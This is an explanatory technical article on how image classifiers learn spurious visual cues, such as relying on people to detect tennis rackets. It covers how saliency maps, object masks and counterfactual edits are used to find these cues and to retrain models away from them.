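# Finding and removing spurious image patterns with saliency maps, object annotations and counterfactual images

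## How a classifier comes to need one object in order to recognise another

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for whether it contains each category on a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on photographs that people have labelled with their contents. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels. The labels don't identify which pixels show the labelled object. If tennis rackets nearly always appear in somebody's hand, seeing a person is evidence that a racket is present, and training can build that evidence into the network.

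Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) describe a classifier that relied partly on the presence of people to recognise rackets. It recognised 86.6% of the rackets in photographs that also showed people, but only 41.2% in photographs that did not. Their paper, *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, calls this kind of dependence a spurious pattern, meaning a regularity that a model uses although it is not part of what defines the class, and that may fail on other data. In this example, the racket is the main object, which the classifier is supposed to detect, and the person is the spurious object. The paper also introduces SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), which finds these patterns by hiding objects and weakens them by retraining on edited images.

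### The photographs

The rackets come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of 328,000 photographs that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe in *Microsoft COCO*. They wanted cluttered everyday scenes rather than pictures of a single object, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which usually returned pictures with many other objects too. The average COCO image contains 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of the images show a single category, compared with more than 60% in the older collections ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. Lin and colleagues chose 91 categories and released outlines for 80 of them in 2014. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 330,000 images in COCO, more than 200,000 of them labelled, with 1.5 million outlined objects and five captions per image.

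People account for nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 outlined objects in the training and validation parts of COCO's 2014 release. The mixture of objects makes COCO good for studying context, but it also gives a classifier many chances to rely on something other than the object it should recognise.

### What training rewards

Plumb and colleagues built their classifier from ResNet18, a small network already trained on other photographs. They replaced its final layer with one suited to the new task, trained that layer, and then adjusted all the weights. They minimised binary cross-entropy. If the network gives a probability p that a racket is present, the penalty is −log p when there is one and −log(1 − p) when there is not, so a confident wrong answer receives a large penalty. Training lowers the average penalty over all the images.

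According to the SPIRE paper, about 3% of COCO images contain a racket and 54% contain a person, but 99% of the racket images contain a person. Roughly one in 18 images with people therefore has a racket, compared with about one in 1,500 images without people. This makes the presence of a person weak evidence for a racket, while the absence of people is close to proof that there is none. A network that lowers its racket score whenever no person is visible will almost never be penalised for it in training.

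Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain the general problem in terms of groups. The average penalty contains no term for the spurious attribute, so training favours that attribute when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the object itself. Rare groups, such as rackets without people, have too little weight in the average to correct this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, prioritises the shortcut in one simplified learning problem. The paper also warns that many repair methods rely on doubtful assumptions about learning, such as that networks always learn the spurious feature faster. It is unclear how far the proof applies to large networks and real photographs.

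The usual test does not catch the problem because developers split their images at random into training and test sets, so a regularity in one set also holds in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer on the training data, so there was no way to tell from that data which rule the network should use. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters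 across the whole picture, could not have taken the location shortcut.

Two processes may be at work inside the network. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), the network encodes the spurious feature mostly in the layers near the input and loses information about the real object mostly in the later ones.

### Four kinds of image

Any collection of photographs can be sorted into four groups by whether each photograph contains the main object and whether it contains the spurious one. Plumb and colleagues call these groups image splits and name them Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither. The table applies the COCO rates above to 10,000 images. The counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

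| Split | Contents | Images in 10,000 | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | racket and person | 297 | 86.6% | 40 |
| Just Main | racket, no person | 3 | 41.2% | 2 |
| Just Spurious | person, no racket | 5,103 | 99.5% | 26 |
| Neither | no racket, no person | 4,597 | about 100% | 0 |

Accuracy over all 10,000 images is about 99.3%, which does not show that the model misses most rackets photographed on their own. The split accuracies do show this, and two differences between them summarise the dependence.

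The recall gap is the accuracy on Both minus the accuracy on Just Main, or 86.6 − 41.2 = 45.4 percentage points. It measures how much worse the model is at finding the main object when the spurious one is missing. Just Main is a tiny group, and where a split was too small, Plumb and colleagues added photographs from Google Images until it had at least 30. With 30 images, the standard error on an accuracy near 41% is about nine points, so the decimal place is not meaningful, but sampling noise does not explain a gap of 45 points. A more serious problem is that the gap alone cannot rule out the effect of other differences between racket photographs with and without people. For example, a racket on a shelf may be smaller in the frame or half hidden.

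The hallucination gap is the accuracy on Neither minus the accuracy on Just Spurious. It measures the opposite mistake, in which the model reports an absent racket because a person is present. The gap is only 0.5 points for the racket, but Just Spurious makes up half of COCO. An error rate of 0.5% on its 5,103 images produces 26 false alarms, or 38% of all the errors in the table. Plumb and colleagues report a similar share, roughly 40%. If accuracy on this split fell from 99.5% to 99.0%, the false alarms would double and outnumber the rackets missed in Both. They therefore judge changes in the gap relative to its starting size, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 points is a 50% reduction.

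### Positive patterns, negative patterns and useful context

The racket pattern is positive because the presence of a person raises the model's score for a racket. In a negative pattern, the presence of one object lowers the score for another. Cats appear in about 4% of COCO images but in only 1% of those with a tie, and Plumb and colleagues found that their model had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. With a negative pattern the gaps tend to change sign, because the model does better on ties without cats than on ties with them.

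Finding either kind of pattern requires testing the model as well as counting which objects appear together in the data. In COCO, people appear in 54% of toothbrush images and 54% of images overall, yet SPIRE identified a pattern linking toothbrush to person. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which two objects co-occurred to a chosen degree, five of their 13 object pairs caused little or no damage to the model, even when the two objects almost always appeared together.

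Context can still be useful. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) point out in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* that neighbouring objects help to tell similar-looking classes apart, and that people also rely on them when a picture is blurred or low in resolution. Lin and colleagues picked cluttered scenes partly because sunglasses, mobile phones and chairs are hard to detect without their surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise an object faster in its expected setting, but that losing this setting affects them much less than it affects a network. Ideally, a model would use context when it is present but still recognise objects without it.

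A person has to decide where useful context ends and a spurious pattern begins. In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found causal definitions in 12. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

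Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" that shows an angler holding up a fish. The angler is irrelevant to naming the fish but matters as much as the fish in a description of the scene. They also observe that no rule generalises to every set of images, so anyone who calls a correlation spurious for failing to generalise has a particular other set in mind, and papers rarely specify which. The judgement is easy for the racket, since a racket left on a bench is still a racket. SPIRE has its user mark each pattern it finds as spurious or valid.

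### Heatmaps, masks and edited images

A saliency map is a heatmap over a photograph that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to a prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) proposed the original version, which computes the scores from a gradient. Near a given image I₀, it approximates the class score S(I) by a linear function, w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S with respect to the pixels at I₀. A pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of w across its three colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network and no labels beyond those used in training. However, the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the pixels, so it may not predict the effect of a large change such as removing a whole person from the picture.

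Class activation maps work on regions instead. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) adds these grids, weighting each by how strongly it counts towards the class: M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), where fₖ is the k-th grid and wₖ its weight. This requires a particular kind of final layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) computes the weights from gradients instead, which extends the technique to other convolutional networks.

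An object mask marks exactly which pixels belong to an object. It is much more precise than a bounding box, the rectangle around an object, which may be mostly background when the object is a person with outstretched arms. Masks take a lot of work to make. Lin and colleagues hired online workers to trace outlines, and every 1,000 took over 22 hours of work. Only about one worker in three passed the training task, and several others then checked each outline. A classifier can be trained with image-level labels alone, but masks are useful afterwards, when a researcher wants to remove an object from an image.

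A counterfactual image is a version of a photograph with one chosen thing changed. Covering the people in a tennis photograph with a grey box, or filling the space with plausible background (inpainting), turns an image from Both into one from Just Main. The racket, the court and the light stay the same, which avoids much of the problem with comparing different photographs. SPIRE's test counts how often the model's answer changes after such an edit. However, a grey box also adds something new to the picture, and a model trained on many such images could learn to use the box as a cue.

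### When the mix of images changes

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. For a spurious pattern, the most informative kind is a change in the proportions of the four splits. On COCO, where 99% of rackets appear with people, the model finds about 86% of the rackets. With the same accuracy on each split, it would find 64% if half the rackets appeared without people, and about 41% in a shop's catalogue of rackets on a white background. Real shifts usually change the photographs themselves as well, so these figures are a first estimate.

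Accuracy is a poor measure for rare objects, because a program that always answered "no racket" would be right on 97% of COCO images. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of reported rackets that are real, and recall, the share of real rackets that the model reports. Raising the score threshold for reporting a racket usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class. A perfect ranking scores 1, or 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

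Both still depend on the images used to compute them. On COCO, a model can raise its AP by using people to find rackets. Plumb and colleagues therefore also compute AP on what they call the balanced distribution, a reweighted mix of the four splits in which a racket is equally likely with or without a person.

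## Can saliency maps reveal a cue that nobody is looking for? A test on X-rays and dog photographs

Split accuracies reveal the racket model's dependence on people, but a developer can compute them only after thinking to sort the photographs by whether they contain people. Saliency maps seem to avoid this problem, because the developer could notice that the heatmaps highlight the wrong thing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag visible in the images.

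### Planting a cue

Adebayo and colleagues planted the cues themselves so that they would know the right answer. They used hand X-rays in five age bands (12,282 for training), knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis (5,778 for training) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added an "MGH" hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty class, so a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones.

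They then checked that each network had learned the cue, using what they call the spurious score. For a cue c that goes with class j, the score is P[f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j], where f(x) is the model's answer for a clean image x and x + c is the same image with the cue added. This is the share of images not already classified as j that switch to j when the cue is added. Models count as dependent if they score above 0.85, and as normal if they score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

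The score measures only one direction of dependence. The racket model would probably count as normal, because its weakness shows mainly when a person is missing, not when one is added.

The study covers four kinds of saliency map, all based on the gradient. The original is the plain gradient map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive values back through the network.

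### Known cues and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues compare heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures look. Within small windows, it compares the pictures' mean values μ, their spreads σ and the covariance σₓᵧ between them:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They estimate that unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

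Their measures differ in which heatmaps they compare:

- **Known-cue detection** takes an image with the cue and compares the dependent model's map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** takes an image without the cue and compares the dependent model's map with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's map looks like a healthy one.
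- **False alarm** takes an image with the cue and makes the same comparison between models. A high value is again bad, because the normal model's map looks like the faulty one's. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

The table gives the range over the four kinds of map.

| Measure | Cue | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
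| Known-cue detection | blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Cause for concern | blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm | blur | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

When the viewer knows about the tag and picks images that contain it, the maps highlight it. They mostly fail on the blur, even though the dependent models rely on it just as heavily. The blur figures are less reliable than the others, because another appendix table gives much higher values (0.49 to 0.92) for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, with no explanation.

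Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown cue. The Guided Backpropagation results support this directly, because on clean images the dependent and normal models produce similar maps (0.64 to 0.75). The other kinds of map score 0.22 to 0.42, which is at most weak similarity on the study's scale, so those maps do differ between the two models. But an engineer with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and two normal networks trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps. The maps also can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it.

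### False alarms

In the dog photographs, the saliency maps of normal models match the tag-only ideal about as well as those of dependent models do (0.73 to 0.81 against 0.71 to 0.88). With the plain gradient, the normal models match it better, at 0.76 against 0.71. A tag that is bright in the saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. The two kinds of model are easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scores 0.67 for dependent models and 0.46 for normal ones.

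Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for the cause by re-examining a well-known demonstration from 2019. In it, a heatmap appeared to show that a classifier was using a photographer's watermark to tell horses from cars. They made three training sets of cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

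Models trained on the unbalanced set came to depend on the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat) was 0.92 on photographs with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in dog and cat photographs.

Five heatmap methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of the average pixel, whichever set the model was trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, compared with 2% to 3% for whether the model was trained on the unbalanced or the half-and-half set. Models trained on the half-and-half set might use the watermark, since they have to discount it to identify the animal underneath. That can't explain the results for models trained without watermarks, whose heatmaps gave the watermarked area the most importance.

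Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow whatever stands out in the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, with no trained model, gave similar results. Clark's team tested one standard convolutional design with default settings, and neither they nor Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, so the problem may be larger or smaller for other networks and maps.

### What people do with the maps

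SSIM is a proxy for a human viewer, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

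Depending on the condition, they saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, explanations from TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions as a control. TCAV uses example pictures of a concept the user chooses, such as a tag, to measure how strongly that concept affects the score for a class. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

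| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the dependent models, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none was effective. The explanations did lower the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the control. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and with influence functions the normal models also got a 3. With a warning, only TCAV lowered the rating to 2.

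TCAV also requires knowing the cue in advance, because someone has to supply pictures of it. In the X-ray tests, its scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist did not differ detectably between models that depended on the cue and normal models.

Later user studies give little reason to expect more from heatmaps. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, showed 40 people heatmaps from a fair face-recognition model beside heatmaps from a biased one. In the biased models' training data, either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time in one pairing, close to chance, and the biased model 58.1% of the time in the other.

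The saliency maps that score best mathematically may not be the ones that help people most. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 166 participants in which Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM most improved participants' ability to judge a classifier. Guided Backpropagation also detected the known tag best in the X-ray tests. Even perfectly accurate highlights may not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people saw correct highlights on time-series charts, but only some of them could then predict the simulated AI's decisions well above chance.

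*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, finds convincing benefits from heatmaps for tasks that depend on knowing which parts of an image matter. In diagnosis, the gain can be very small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.

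### Does a classifier see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the SSIM measures and the conclusion drawn from them. In their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 to 0.996, and ideal heatmaps scored 0.990 to 1.000. The noise scores are hard to reconcile with the estimate that unrelated images score below 0.005. The constants in the formula may explain the discrepancy, because their usual values depend on the assumed range of the pixels. If a heatmap's values are small compared with that range, the constants dominate and almost any two maps score close to 1. SSIM values therefore can't be interpreted without a random baseline from the same set-up.

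Cardozo and colleagues replace the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts from a model's heatmap whether the model depends on a cue. As cues, they added a small square, a stripe or whole-image noise to pictures of computer-drawn shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 dependent models and 100 normal ones, then used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the remaining 30 of each to test it. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's test accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

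With Integrated Gradients, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on rendered 3D scenes. In the 3D scenes, accuracy stayed above 0.98 even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. The heatmaps of dependent models are different, which fits the low similarity that Adebayo and colleagues found on clean images.

Cardozo and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that heatmaps can reveal an unknown cue, though. The second classifier learned from 140 models, half of which the researchers had deliberately made dependent on the cue being tested. Anyone who can build such a collection already knows the cue and could compute the spurious score directly. A more relevant test would train the second classifier on some cues and try it on others. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't see the information the second classifier uses, so the two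 papers largely agree about the engineer with the knee X-rays.

### Cues with no place in the picture

A heatmap can't highlight a cue that is missing from the image, even when its absence causes the error. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network used a planted red patch to tell sheep from cows, then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the missing patch, which appeared only in a map of the training image that had most influenced the error. The missed rackets are a similar case, since those photographs contain no person to highlight.

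Other cues, such as brightness, cover the whole image. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal photographs in a training set and brightened half the vehicles. Models trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar photographs and 0.64 when brightness no longer went with the class. For four of the five heatmap methods, the importance assigned to lightness increased with the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the model had learned.

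Cameras and image files leave traces that people can hardly see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 vision encoders, networks that turn a photograph into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Simple classifiers could recover details of the camera and file from those numbers. For some encoders trained on captioned pictures, the classifiers identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. With 95% of the photograph masked, they still identified the camera's maker over 20% of the time for every encoder of this type, compared with 11% by chance.

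These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to match the pairs. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training data. In a large web collection, for instance, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its training photographs used that setting. The more photographs used it, the more the networks relied on compression. Accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs compressed with their class's setting.

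Training with random colour changes, blur and greyscale reduced the networks' sensitivity to both file and camera traces. It also raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Neither camera study tests saliency maps, but compression alters pixels all over a photograph, so a map that ranks regions has no particular region to highlight. The researchers detected these cues by testing for each one specifically, using labels for the cameras and file settings.

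### What a map can confirm

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who already suspects a visible cue to choose images that contain it and compute the saliency map for the class associated with it. If the map highlights the cue, the suspicion is still worth checking, because normal models often produce the same result. The direct check is to add or remove the cue and count how often the model's answer changes. This works for a blur as well as a tag and needs no saliency map, but it requires a list of cues to try. That list can come from people who label what a network's neurons highlight, or from existing annotations such as COCO's object outlines.

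## Salient ImageNet: labelling heatmaps and training with them

ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each, but its labels don't record what else is in the picture. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) compiled a list of cues by asking people what a network's neurons respond to. People looked at only five photographs per neuron, and the neuron's heatmaps then marked the same cue in many more.

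### From neurons to masks

A ResNet-50 network reduces each photograph to 2,048 numbers, one per neuron, and its final layer computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers. It is often hard to tell what a neuron in an ordinary network responds to, so Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network, whose training images include small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Earlier work had found that neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise.

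To find the neurons that matter for class i, they took the training images that the network assigns to that class and computed an importance value for each neuron j:

IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's mean activation over those images and wᵢⱼ is its weight in the class score. Salient ImageNet kept the five highest-ranking neurons for each class. An earlier method ranked neurons by their connection with the network's mistakes, so it would miss a cue that nearly always leads the network to the right answer.

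Five online workers judged each pair of neuron and class. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it further. The altered copies helped when a heatmap covered two things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as "core" for that class if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other answers.

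Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, favouring those that several networks classified best or worst. The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 neuron-class pairs as spurious, across 93 classes. They marked all five neurons as spurious for the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes. The true number of spurious cues is probably higher, because spurious neurons were more common at ranks four and five than near the top, and the workers examined only the top five neurons for each class.

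For each pair, they then took the class's 65 images with the highest activation and reused the heatmaps as soft masks, with values between 0 and 1 instead of a sharp outline, so nobody had to draw the masks. Workers compared the five of these 65 images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps showed the same thing. The dataset has 52,521 images. It can't include cues that a heatmap doesn't show, such as the compression traces in the camera studies.

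### Adding noise to the surroundings

Singla and Feizi used the masks to test other networks. They added random noise z to an image x in proportion to the mask m:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise, usually 0.25. Salient ImageNet uses noise instead of a black patch because networks rarely see black patches in training, so the unfamiliar patch might itself cause an error. Mild noise also leaves the object visible if the mask is inaccurate.

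An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images in the drake (male duck) class. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Over all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

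The masks overlap, however, so noise meant for the water may also fall on the duck. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) pointed out this problem in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and changed the test. They first extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, which gave 5,000 pairs, including 630 spurious pairs across 357 classes. They then merged the core masks for each image, enlarged the result slightly and treated everything outside it as surroundings. They measured core accuracy by adding noise to the surroundings, and spurious accuracy by adding noise to the object.

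A network that tolerates noise well will score high on both accuracies. Relative core sensitivity adjusts for this by dividing the difference between them by the largest difference possible for their average. Across 42 networks, it averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other from the early layers. Adversarial training lowered it from 0.44 to 0.38 for ResNets, so the type of network that supplies the masks seems to rely on surroundings somewhat more than an ordinary ResNet does. Normal test accuracy was a poor guide to core accuracy, since two networks within 0.37 points of each other on clean images differed by 9.23 points on that measure.

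### Photographs of the cue alone

A network that fails to recognize a duck when noise is added to the water might still never label water alone as a duck. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues that produce the wrong label on their own, and confirmed them with real photographs. Their main example is the hummingbird class, which networks assign to photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird.

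They also started from the last layer of an adversarially trained network, but used combinations of neurons. For class k, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight to get a vector ψₖ(x). Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the directions vₗ in which this vector varies most among the class's training images. Each direction contributes

αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

to the class score, where ψ̄ₖ is the class average, 1 is a vector of ones and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the score.

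The directions are at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different groups of training photographs. One direction picked out feeders, which appear in 15% of the hummingbird images. The neuron ranking used for Salient ImageNet missed the feeders because its top five neurons highlighted similar photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey image and altered it to increase αₗ, to see what a direction represents. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently labelled it a hummingbird, the feeder was probably a spurious cue. One researcher reviewed ten directions for each ImageNet class in about 13 hours, and a second checked the findings. They agreed on 322 spurious cues in 233 classes.

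They chose 100 of these cues and, for each, collected 75 photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They named the collection Spurious ImageNet. They score a network by AUROC, which here is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability on a photograph of the object than on one showing only the cue. They included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often cues such as feeders cause errors in general.

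Since the contributions add up to the score, they can also be subtracted without retraining. The correction, called SpuFix, is

fₖ^SpuFix(x) = fₖ(x) − Σₗ max{αₗ(x), 0}

where the sum covers the directions that people marked as spurious. For other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues first find the directions that vary most closely with the original ones over the training images.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
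|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

SpuFix needs almost no resources, but its benefit is small except in the adversarially trained networks. Pre-training helped ConvNeXt-L far more, perhaps because ImageNet-21k is larger and has a separate class for bird feeders. SpuFix also does not change negative contributions, so a hummingbird photograph can still score lower because it lacks a feeder. It would reduce false alarms, but probably not errors like the missed rackets in photographs without people.

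### Penalties for using the wrong pixels

Masks can also guide training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a loss, now known as RRR, that penalises a network for being sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The cross-entropy term, with labels y and predicted probabilities ŷ, is small when the network gives the correct labels high probability, and the λ₂ term keeps the network's weights θ small. In the λ₁ term, Aₙ_d is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when a slight change to an irrelevant pixel would alter the predictions.

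Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade matched the digit in training but was random in the test. A small network that scored 96% on normal digits scored 55% on these, and adding the penalty restored its normal accuracy. They recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size, instead of tuning it on held-out data that may contain the same cue.

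Penalising a gradient takes a lot of computation because training requires the gradient of a gradient. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) as an alternative. CDEP splits the output of every layer into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part γ for everything else. At the last layer, β is the group's contribution to the class score. Training adds a penalty of λ|β − target|, where the target is zero for a region the network should ignore.

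Their main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. A program located the patches by colour. On test images without patches, CDEP reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for ordinary training and 0.75 for RRR. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training set gave 0.88, so the penalty did little better than this much simpler remedy. The RRR result may be unfairly low, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try fewer settings.

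Singla and colleagues had masks for over a million images, enough to train on ImageNet itself. Their Core Risk Minimization looks for the weights θ that give the lowest expected loss when noise covers everything except the object:

min_θ E[ℓ(f_θ(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y)]

Here c is the core mask. If an image has no mask, c is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to ordinary training. In practice they added noise to a random half of the batches, because adding it to every batch lowered accuracy on clean images. They also tried a saliency penalty, the squared gradient of the loss outside the object. The table gives the average and spread over four runs.

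| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37 ± 0.67 | 52.02 ± 1.95 | 12.12 ± 1.75 |
| Noise | 73.74 ± 0.69 | 59.23 ± 6.36 | 11.49 ± 5.67 |
| Saliency penalty | 75.06 ± 0.11 | 54.37 ± 1.66 | 12.37 ± 2.39 |
| Noise and penalty | 74.95 ± 0.19 | 63.86 ± 2.92 | 8.97 ± 2.95 |

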